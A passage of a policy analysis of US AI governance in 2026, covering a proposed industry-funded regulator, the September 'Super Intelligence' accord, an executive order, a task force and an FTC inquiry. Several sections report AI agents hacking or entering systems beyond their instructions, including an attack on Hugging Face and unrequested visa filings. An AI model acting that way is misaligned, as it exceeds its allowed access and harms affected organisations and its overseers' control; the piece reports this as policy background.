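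If courts treated an AI body the same way, it could probably test models and recommend a delay, but an agency might have to review any ban before it took effect. Waiting for that review would matter most in an emergency. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the agency impose a temporary ban itself.

Courts have also asked whether the supervising agency can change the private body's rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind the horse-racing authority, partly because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules, and Congress amended the law within weeks. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas examined the issue for AI in a paper posted in August, as the draft order was stalling. He argues in the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that existing government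 systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards.

A purely voluntary body would largely avoid the constitutional problem, because it would have no government power to misuse.

### Expertise, pay and speed

The best argument for an industry-funded regulator is that the government struggles to hire people who can test frontier models. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay civil servants. A private body could pay that much, and could borrow staff from developers to keep its knowledge current. Thomas also expects it to write rules faster than an agency, especially if the agency can issue its own rule when the body is slow.

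His other argument is that a private board would be more politically independent. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he writes, a president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, while a private board would be harder to purge. This advantage is limited because the same president would still control the agency that approves the board's rules.

Critics can reply that Congress could give an ordinary agency better pay and industry funding. Thomas accepts this in theory but says that Congress has never given a direct regulator the whole package. Congress has come closer than he suggests with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges them fees and pays its staff more than most agencies do, though far less than $1 million.

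### Capture, secrecy and small developers

Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring brokerages over investors, and that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low. Some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved FINRA's "restricted" label for high-risk firms, but FINRA applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation, so it may have an interest in criticizing FINRA, but it used public records.

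Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated them. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but would keep industry money out of defining what counts as safe and have independent institutions run the evaluations. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, also draws on financial regulation and concludes that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

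Thomas would guard against industry capture by giving independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. He would also fund the regulator through a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its share. These are good answers, but the strongest need a statute. An order could recommend an independent majority but could not impose the levy or give the supervising agency a new power to overrule the board.

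The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised a related problem with Hassabis's plan to start with a voluntary stage. Kahn reports that Bengio understood the pragmatic case for it but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules and independent audits of whether companies met them. Without a date or a test for moving to mandatory rules, developers could prolong the voluntary stage for years by arguing that the science was not ready.

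The comparison with financial regulation also leaves out a security problem. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an AI body with early access to every leading laboratory would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, whereas FINRA's examiners do not handle secrets that would help a foreign military. They suggest deciding in advance which findings to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify.

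The effect on small developers depends largely on who decides which models count as frontier models. Hassabis would leave this to the standards body. Thomas would give it to the supervising agency, because established companies could otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves. He would start at 10^26 training operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, and argues that taking part would cost very little compared with a training run of that size. This removes most of the concern about startups, at least until training on that scale becomes cheap.

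Open-weight models are harder to include, because their developers may earn nothing from American users and have little reason to pay for tests. Thomas suggests that the government pay for the tests and that a public register list the open-weight models that have passed. Companies that deploy them would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. They would have no vote on the rules, however, which is close to what Zuckerberg and the others feared. Enforcement would also work much better against businesses than against individuals, who could still download an unapproved model and run it at home.

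## The September 2026 accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise of internal controls and outside audits for the most capable AI models. The draft order for an industry-funded regulator had stalled the month before. The accord created no regulator and at first set no deadlines, but officials and the companies agreed on some in December.

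### Break-ins by AI agents

AI agents caused a series of security incidents in 2026, several of them during developers' own tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic and other developers later made similar disclosures. In September OpenAI reported that its models had also unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but said they had reached only public information (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). It had published a blueprint for a federal framework in June (discussed in Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's Dario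 Amodei said in September that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

### Why the White House chose a promise

Trump, by contrast, called warnings about AI a "hoax" that month, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" in AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that a prosperous future depended partly on "responsible companies" and would not come from a global regulator, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

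Doing nothing would have been politically awkward, though. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and 73% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI laboratories were doing too little to prevent serious harm, according to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*. A signed promise let Trump respond to that worry without creating a duty his agencies would have to enforce.

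He would also have had trouble imposing the same measures by executive order. A president cannot make a private company hire an auditor or set up a board committee unless a statute gives him that power. Using the Defense Production Act to change how a company's board is organized would have stretched the act much further than Biden's reporting requirement did.

The failure of the May order probably mattered too. A White House team had spent months negotiating it, and David Sacks's last-minute call to Trump left Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles unhappy, Mint reported. The accord seems to have taken about a week. One unnamed source told Semafor that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before the signing, according to Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). *‘This is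 a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at the dinner and then wrote the draft.

Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had raised concerns with Trump about the industry-funded regulator, and all three signed the accord. Executives are unlikely to complain to the president about obligations that one of them drafted. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

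### What the companies promised

Zuckerberg and Huang signed alongside Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk signed for xAI, which had become part of SpaceX, so some accounts list SpaceX or SpaceXAI instead. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

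The accord has four layers of controls and audits. The table draws on Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

| Layer | What each company should do | What the accord leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and which results should stop training or a release |
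| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can overrule managers who want to launch |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Who counts as independent, how much access they get and what method they use |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal and external reviewers, and ensure that someone fixes any problems | Who counts as independent, and what the committee must tell the public |

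In the third layer, auditors check whether a company's controls work "as intended", which means measuring them against the company's own intentions. A company with modest aims could therefore pass easily, even with better auditors. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might solve this problem if the standards are demanding.

A board committee may also be less independent than it appears. For example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

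The accord has no legal force of its own. The newsletter AI Central points out in *Incumbent Advantage* that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The text is a little firmer at the end, where, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the signatories committed their companies to the controls and audits whether or not these become law.

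How much the companies had to change is also uncertain. AI Central claims that every signatory already operated all four layers. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reported only that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. The AP account is more believable, since the companies later agreed to hire auditors and form internal teams by the end of the year.

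The regular meetings also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring warns that competitors who set standards together may face antitrust claims, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to "pace" development. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act could have protected the participating companies from such claims.

### Executive Order 14434 and the word "artificial"

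On the day of the signing, Trump also issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new documents and declares that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term where the order applies. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. According to Arnold & Porter, NIST soon posted a notice that it was updating its communications.

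The order does not mention the accord and imposes nothing on companies. On 8 October Trump wrote on Truth Social that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

The order's request for a new legal definition could matter more than the vocabulary. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to send draft legislative language to the president, who could then decide whether to propose it to Congress. In the draft, he had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the one in Title 15, and suggest matching changes to other laws. A narrower or broader definition could change which products fall under laws that rely on the current one.

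There was no public sign by early December that Kratsios had delivered the draft. The order does not specify whether the White House will publish it, so he may have delivered it privately by the deadline.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort and promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists its leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

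Trump gave the task force a very broad job. It must keep the United States ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests, and coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), it must also review how agencies learn about hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend ways to respond better under existing powers.

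The group held its first meeting on 15 October. Clayton described the results to CNBC the next day, and CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* summarized them:

- Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, which will develop ways for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks.
- Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility.
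- Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross lead a working group on carrying out the accord.
- Sacks leads a study of AI's risks.

Sacks stopped the May order because he thought it went too far, but he had accepted that models like Mythos were dangerous. Companies may find it harder to dismiss a warning from him than one from a known supporter of regulation.

The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due by 1 February 2027 if that period runs from Trump's announcement, or by 12 February if it runs from the first meeting, when the members formally set the group up for 120 days. The report is also supposed to recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing AI, so the larger decision on regulation will wait at least until the report is delivered.

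### Who pays when an agent breaks in

The group is also considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). For instance, if an AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company could sue the developer for negligence. It would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage.

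Ferguson has said he avoids treating AI tools like people. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, quotes him as arguing that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He is right that a developer should not be able to blame its software, but his example is easy because somebody gave the instruction. In the incidents that caused the alarm, agents went beyond their instructions, so a court would have to decide how much effort the developer should have put into containing them.

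Clayton's view was stricter. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Taken literally, this would make even a careful developer liable. American courts apply a similar rule to some defective products, but it is far from certain that they would extend it to an AI agent.

Clayton was discussing a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. He said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations repair their systems. He also used the case to explain why the group was considering mandatory reporting by developers. If the group recommends mandatory reporting, the administration will need a legal basis, most obviously a new statute or the Defense Production Act.

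### The first deadlines

On 3 December, members of the group met representatives of all six companies and set dates for parts of the accord. CNA published most of the milestones. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a longer passage of the White House statement.

| Date | Milestone | Layer of the accord |
|---|---|---|
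| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Second |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Third |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity | First |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | First |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Fourth |

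These dates make the accord much easier to check, because outsiders can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor and which one. The milestones also show that the work was still at an early stage. By the end of December the companies must produce only a plan for the technical controls, and the statement set no deadline for getting the controls working. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against.

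"Minimum internal standards" could mean one set for all six companies or six separate sets. A common set would let outsiders compare the companies, but the companies would have to agree on it, which could take longer and add to the antitrust risk.

### Could breaking the accord be illegal?

A company would not break any law by ignoring the accord, but it might violate the FTC Act if it misled people about what it was doing. Under the FTC's usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies.

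The accord's purpose would help the FTC in such a case. The signatories presented the controls as a way to give customers and the public more confidence in AI systems, so a company could hardly argue that it had meant the promise only for the White House. But the wording would help the company, because saying that developers "should" monitor their models is closer to an opinion about good practice than a claim about what one developer does, although the closing commitment is stronger.

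The December milestones are more useful to the FTC because they are specific. If a company announces in January that an independent auditor is checking its models, but it has hired nobody, that would be a fairly simple deception case. If the company instead admits that it is still looking for an auditor, it has missed the deadline but probably misled few people after that date.

Deception law therefore encourages honesty more than safety. A company can lower its legal risk by promising less, and Microsoft and Amazon cannot break this promise because they did not sign it. The penalty for a first deception case may also be mild, since the FTC often gets an order to stop, with fines only if the company disobeys.

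Arnold & Porter identifies other possible consequences. The Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a public company, such as Meta, Nvidia or Google's parent, Alphabet, departed from its commitment in a way that seriously misled investors. Voluntary standards can also influence what courts regard as reasonable care. In a negligence case, the victim of an AI break-in could point out that the developer had publicly endorsed outside audits but not bought one. If audits become normal practice in the industry, courts could also expect them of companies that never signed.

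Someone would still have to discover a breach and want to act on it. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The FTC can demand documents, but its chairman helps lead the group carrying out the accord, and he may not be eager to show that a signatory broke it.

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC was already investigating the industry when the companies signed. A senior official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, the day after the ceremony, and said it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The New York Post had reported it first. The FTC took early steps before OpenAI's July disclosure about Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express, so the later incidents made an existing inquiry more urgent.

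The investigators are looking for unfair or deceptive practices. Unfairness may fit the break-ins better than deception because it does not depend on a promise. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that harm. The FTC could apply that test to a developer that let its agents operate freely on the internet without proper safeguards, but it would have to show harm to consumers, not only to other companies.

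At the end of September the FTC planned to send formal demands for documents and to seek testimony from top executives. ChannelNews reports that METR, a research group that has investigated some of the incidents for AI companies, was also among the organizations involved. The documents and testimony might produce the most detailed public account so far of what went wrong. But if federal investigators regularly obtain evaluators' notes, companies may tell evaluators less, which would weaken the outside audits that the accord calls for.

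Ferguson does not want new legislation. He said in September that there were plenty of laws for AI, and Baker Botts reports that he has warned against letting companies use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. An FTC official told the New York Post that the agency was not telling the labs to stop. Keith noted on 1 October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

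### Arguments over self-policing

"I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters after the signing. Clayton argued that the government should avoid slowing American companies, because falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. If researchers find a better way to monitor agents, for example, the companies can adopt it without waiting for an agency to change a rule.

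The accord also covers some dangers that the June order missed. It applies during training as well as shortly before release, and it covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. Several of the agents that caused trouble were still in testing, so controls inside the laboratory are probably the right place to start.

Critics doubt that companies will apply those controls when they are expensive. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and said the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center at Harvard, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The accord does little about that race, because a signatory that delays a model to fix a problem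 still loses customers to one that does not.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster". AI Central's complaint is that the accord could help large companies write future law to suit themselves. The accord says that codifying its four layers "may make sense" over time. If Congress did so, the signatories would already comply, while smaller developers would have to pay to catch up. The concern about who drafts the standards is fair, but an auditor costs little compared with training a frontier model, and developers below the frontier would not need one if Congress kept the same scope. The newsletter's stronger point is that the accord calls for less than some signatories had publicly demanded that month.

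The Biden administration's voluntary commitments of 2023 offer some evidence about what to expect. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, had joined by the time Trump won the 2024 election. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that found progress on red-team testing, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, but less on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems. FedScoop cautioned that the companies might have done this work without the pledge. When it asked all 16 after the election whether they would keep their promises, only some said yes, and Anthropic declined to comment.

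On that record, the six companies will probably build the internal controls and teams, which they need for their own protection anyway. They have less reason to publish an unfavorable audit. Illinois had already required safety audits by law, but the accord's signatories could still choose what to reveal. Even after signing, Amodei was guarded at the White House, saying that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

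## Why the orders were delayed or narrowed

Between November 2025 and August 2026, the White House delayed three draft orders on AI. In the same period, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models three days after their release. The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | Trigger | Lead | Binding on companies? | Delay | What was cut | Reason stated | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
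| Repeals, 2025 | Change of president | White House; Commerce for the diffusion rule | Ended or suspended binding rules | None for the repeals; 555 days from dropping the diffusion rule to its replacement | Reporting duty, most AI cyber tasks, control on model weights | Barriers to innovation | Nvidia's opposition to the diffusion rule |
| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Failed moratorium in Congress | Justice, Commerce | No | 20 days from the reported pause to the signing | Criticism of California; scope of the proposed statute | None for the pause | Fallback in case Congress did not act |
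| Order withdrawn on 21 May 2026 | Claude Mythos | Treasury, NSA and CISA for testing | Voluntary | 12 days | Nothing yet | Disliked parts of the text; China | David Sacks's call; absent executives |
| Order signed on 2 June 2026 | Claude Mythos | Same | Voluntary | Clearinghouse announced 12 days late | Access window, from 90 days to 30 | None; Bessent said only a deadline had changed | Compromise with Sacks and industry |
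| Restrictions on single companies, 2026 | Contract dispute; jailbreak report; GPT-5.6 launch | Pentagon; Commerce; White House offices | Yes for Anthropic; a request to OpenAI | None; export letter came 3 days after release | All export limits, after 18 days | Supply-chain risk; foreign military use | Feud with Anthropic; Amazon's warning |
| Draft for an industry-funded regulator, summer 2026 | Complaints about the June restrictions; Wall Street's fears | Treasury | Unpublished | No known signature 139 days after the first report | Whole order | None | Objections from Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang |
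| Accord, September 2026 | Break-ins by AI agents | White House | Voluntary | None for the signing; officials set the first deadlines 65 days later | No regulator | Trust in self-policing | Zuckerberg's draft |

### Postponed, narrowed or barely carried out

A late order, a weaker order and an order that agencies barely carry out can have different causes, though news reports often treat them as one problem. The June order had some of each problem. Trump signed it 12 days late, it gave testers a third of the time the May draft allowed, and the White House had not published the testing framework by mid-October.

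The 12-day delay probably did little harm. Agencies would have needed two more months to design the framework anyway, and developers did not wait for it. On the day Trump signed, Anthropic said it was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organizations to 200, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

The shorter window is a more lasting change. The December order was also somewhat weakened before Trump signed it, though mostly in its tone and in what the White House could propose to Congress. Trump never signed the draft for an industry-funded regulator. The September accord left the companies with a promise instead of a regulator, though it did not come from that draft.

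Weak implementation is the hardest of these outcomes to measure. In 2017, The Intercept's *Trump Assigned Himself an Awful Lot of Homework That Isn’t Getting Done* reported that most of Trump's early orders only told agencies to review or report on something, and that the work was falling behind. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) notes that scholars struggle to observe what agencies do after a president signs an order. It looks at whether an agency publishes a final rule in response. That test would miss most of the June order, which mainly calls for directives, a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

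The secrecy makes the problem worse. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order does not require agencies to give Congress even an unclassified summary. It also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the program is working.

There are signs of both. In late August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, and the NSA had a key role in the testing program, although its deputy director did not name the companies involved (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). But CISA, which shares responsibility for the tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute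 at New York University. The White House has also proposed cutting CISA's budget by another $700 million.

CAISI is also struggling. By November it had no permanent director, received $10 million a year and had stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI's troubles suggest that testing models was a low priority, but they don't show that agencies neglected the June order, which gave CAISI no task.

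### How long orders usually take

Delay is normal for executive orders. The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige studied a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 executive orders that presidents issued between 1937 and 2004. *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*, a review of his book in Notice & Comment, reports that the sampled orders took between 1 and 1,646 days to produce. The median was 33 days, but a few very slow orders raised the mean to 76.4.

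By that standard, the June order was fairly quick. According to TechCentral.ie, the National Cyber Director's office began working on it with AI companies at the end of April, about five weeks before it was signed. Even counting from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April, the order took 56 days. The comparison is rough because the White House has not published the date of its first draft.

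White Houses also drop many drafts. Rudalevige found 237 unissued orders in the budget office's archives, and the most common reason they were dropped, in 37.1% of cases, was "bureaucratic dissent". He found them separately from his sample, so the figures do not show what share of all drafts fail, but they make the stalled draft on a regulator look less unusual. That draft is still odd because the reported objections came mainly from company heads, not from agencies.

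Historical averages may be a poor guide to Trump, though. He signed 217 orders in the first ten months of his second term, while presidents over the previous five decades averaged 46 a year. His staff have also skipped normal review. According to another post on Notice & Comment, agencies outside the White House never saw some early orders of his first term, and his first travel ban apparently never reached the budget office.

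Former officials disagreed about how quickly to expect an order. In Federal News Network's *Countdown to shutdown*, Seth Harris, who worked on orders under President Barack Obama, called a week "a very short period of time". Robert Shea, formerly of the budget office, told the trade outlet that a White House could move very quickly on a priority. Both can be right. The spring order wasn't slow, but that doesn't explain why it was cancelled three hours before the ceremony.

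### Fear of losing ground to China

Trump gave this reason himself on 21 May, so it does not depend on unnamed sources. It is also consistent with the 2025 repeals and the December order, which officials defended as ways to keep American companies ahead.

Concern about the race with China does not explain the events of June well. Nothing obvious changed in that race in the 12 days before Trump signed almost the same text. Ten days after he signed, Commerce restricted two of the most capable American models. Officials who cared most about keeping the American lead would have had good reason to try something milder first.

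Fear of China also led some officials to want more testing, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which relays a Washington Post report. Sacks used the same fear to argue against long reviews. In July, the release of a strong Chinese model made officials work faster on the proposed regulator. Concern about China therefore helps explain why officials thought AI policy was urgent, but not which policy they chose.

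Trump's stated reason also matches the argument Sacks had just made to him. But Trump may well have believed it already, since his administration had talked about AI dominance from its first week, so his public statement does not show whether he would have cancelled the signing without Sacks's call.

### Calls from company heads and investors

CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded from the delay and the weaker text that technology executives hold "an astonishing sway" over the executive branch. Sacks's call in May and the executives' objections to the regulator support this view. The accord does too, if Gold and Stan are right that Mark Zuckerberg shaped and drafted it. The accord took about a week, so executives could apparently speed up a measure as well as stop one.

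Companies also had a more formal way to influence the May draft, and they had weeks to raise objections before anyone telephoned Trump. TechCentral.ie reports that the National Cyber Director's office met large technology companies individually and jointly, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told the office which wording they could not accept. According to the outlet's source, the office's lawyers asked industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements at the start.

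Consultation is supposed to prevent surprises. *Central Clearance as Presidential Management* (Rudalevige 2020) explains that circulating drafts among agencies gives a president information that a single department might hide or overlook. It quotes a budget official who argued in 1962 that orders handled this way came out faster and gave the president more protection. In May, Sacks had been able to raise his concerns with officials earlier in the week, but he went to Trump on the morning of the ceremony, which left them little chance to answer or adjust the text.

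Companies' private access to officials does not explain the December order well. Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal preemption of state laws, but the White House paused the draft. The known objections came from members of Congress and governors. Companies that had asked for a 14-day limit in the June order had to accept 30 days. Anthropic's contacts did not protect it from the export letter either, although its chief executive had recently met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*.

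The evidence is strongest for Sacks, whose call several outlets reported from their own sources. It is weak for Elon Musk and Zuckerberg in May. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, credited all three men, but Musk and Meta publicly denied it. The fullest account of the stalled regulator comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources, and Gold's account of the accord's origin comes from one unnamed person.

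The callers may also have found Trump easy to persuade. Aides told WIRED that he was perhaps the biggest obstacle to reviving the order. "Resolving the infighting only matters if it gets Trump to yes," one official said.

### Rivalry among agencies

Going by Rudalevige's archive, disagreement inside the government is a likely cause, even before considering the details of these orders. There was plenty of it in spring 2026. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that the response to Mythos had set off a "turf clash" and that Bessent thought a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly.

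*AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) treats this as a failure of coordination. Congress created the National Cyber Director's office in 2021 to coordinate agencies, but gave it few powers of its own. It has about 85 employees, and its director, Sean Cairncross, told the Senate that he lacked a technical background in cybersecurity. In Frazier's view, the office's influence depends too much on how close its director is to the president.

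Reports conflict on Cairncross's position. Frazier, drawing on Politico, describes him as hesitant about a stronger response. WIRED lists him with Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles among those trying to revive the order. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, calls the signed order a win for both Cairncross and Bessent. Perhaps Cairncross wanted an order but preferred to move more slowly than Bessent, or became keener once it was clear security agencies would lead the testing. All three accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, so it's difficult to choose between them.

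Accounts also differ on how hard Commerce fought. The Washington Post described a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides, while WIRED's sources said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick played a minimal role in the order, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to models. Lutnick's staff may have defended CAISI while he stayed out of the drafting.

Rivalry did not stop the signing, however. By the week of 18 May, officials had a text ready to present to Trump, and Frazier writes that neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance that he would postpone it. The disputes may have taken up some of the preceding weeks, and may also have shaped the final text, which has agencies consult Wiles, through Cairncross, about the benchmark and framework. CSIS saw her role as a sign that politics had taken priority over technical expertise.

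Rivalry better explains what happened after the signing. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Cairncross and other officials had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. The same sources said CAISI's announcement in May was deleted because the White House wanted it removed while officials finished the order.

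Later in the year, officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics feared political interference, but others thought closer ties to Trump might bring the center more attention and money. Most of the evidence for rivalry comes from unnamed sources, but several outlets found it independently, and it was publicly visible that the announcement had disappeared and the reports had stopped.

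### Lack of power over developers

Limits on Trump's legal authority help explain why the June order and the accord are voluntary, and why the December order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court instead of cancelling them. The evidence for these limits comes from public statutes and orders and does not depend on anyone's account of a private meeting.

Legal limits do not explain the delay in May. A president needs no special power to invite companies to share their models, and the draft order invoked none. The main press accounts of the cancellation describe worries about China, cost and future regulation, not a warning from lawyers.

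Officials sometimes acted despite weak legal authority. Lutnick relied on a novel reading of export law to restrict Anthropic's models, and Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require safety reports. The Trump administration lacked a clear power over all frontier developers, but it was sometimes willing to interpret its existing powers broadly.

The legal gap may have done more harm after the signing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no developer or federal official has to follow CAISI's advice. In May, when the five largest testing agreements were in place, CAISI still had no permanent legal standing, and bills to provide it had not passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House could therefore remove CAISI's director after four days and halt CAISI's reports without changing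 any law.

The lack of a statute was a real obstacle for the proposed regulator, because an order could not have forced developers to join. But the reported complaints were about who would run it. Lawyers may have raised other problems privately, but there is no public evidence that these problems stopped the draft.

### The earlier promise not to regulate

Trump took office promising to remove rules on AI, and his officials then had trouble describing a security test without making it sound like a rule. A former federal official told CyberScoop that the administration's early tone had been "no institution of guardrails" and that it now had no better word than "guardrails" for what it wanted to do. Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan, told the Associated Press that officials did not want to regulate frontier companies because it was "politically risky in a million different ways",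 according to the Los Angeles Times.

This helps explain why the June order opens by attributing American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. It probably also explains why White House officials backed away so quickly from Kevin Hassett's comparison with drug approval.

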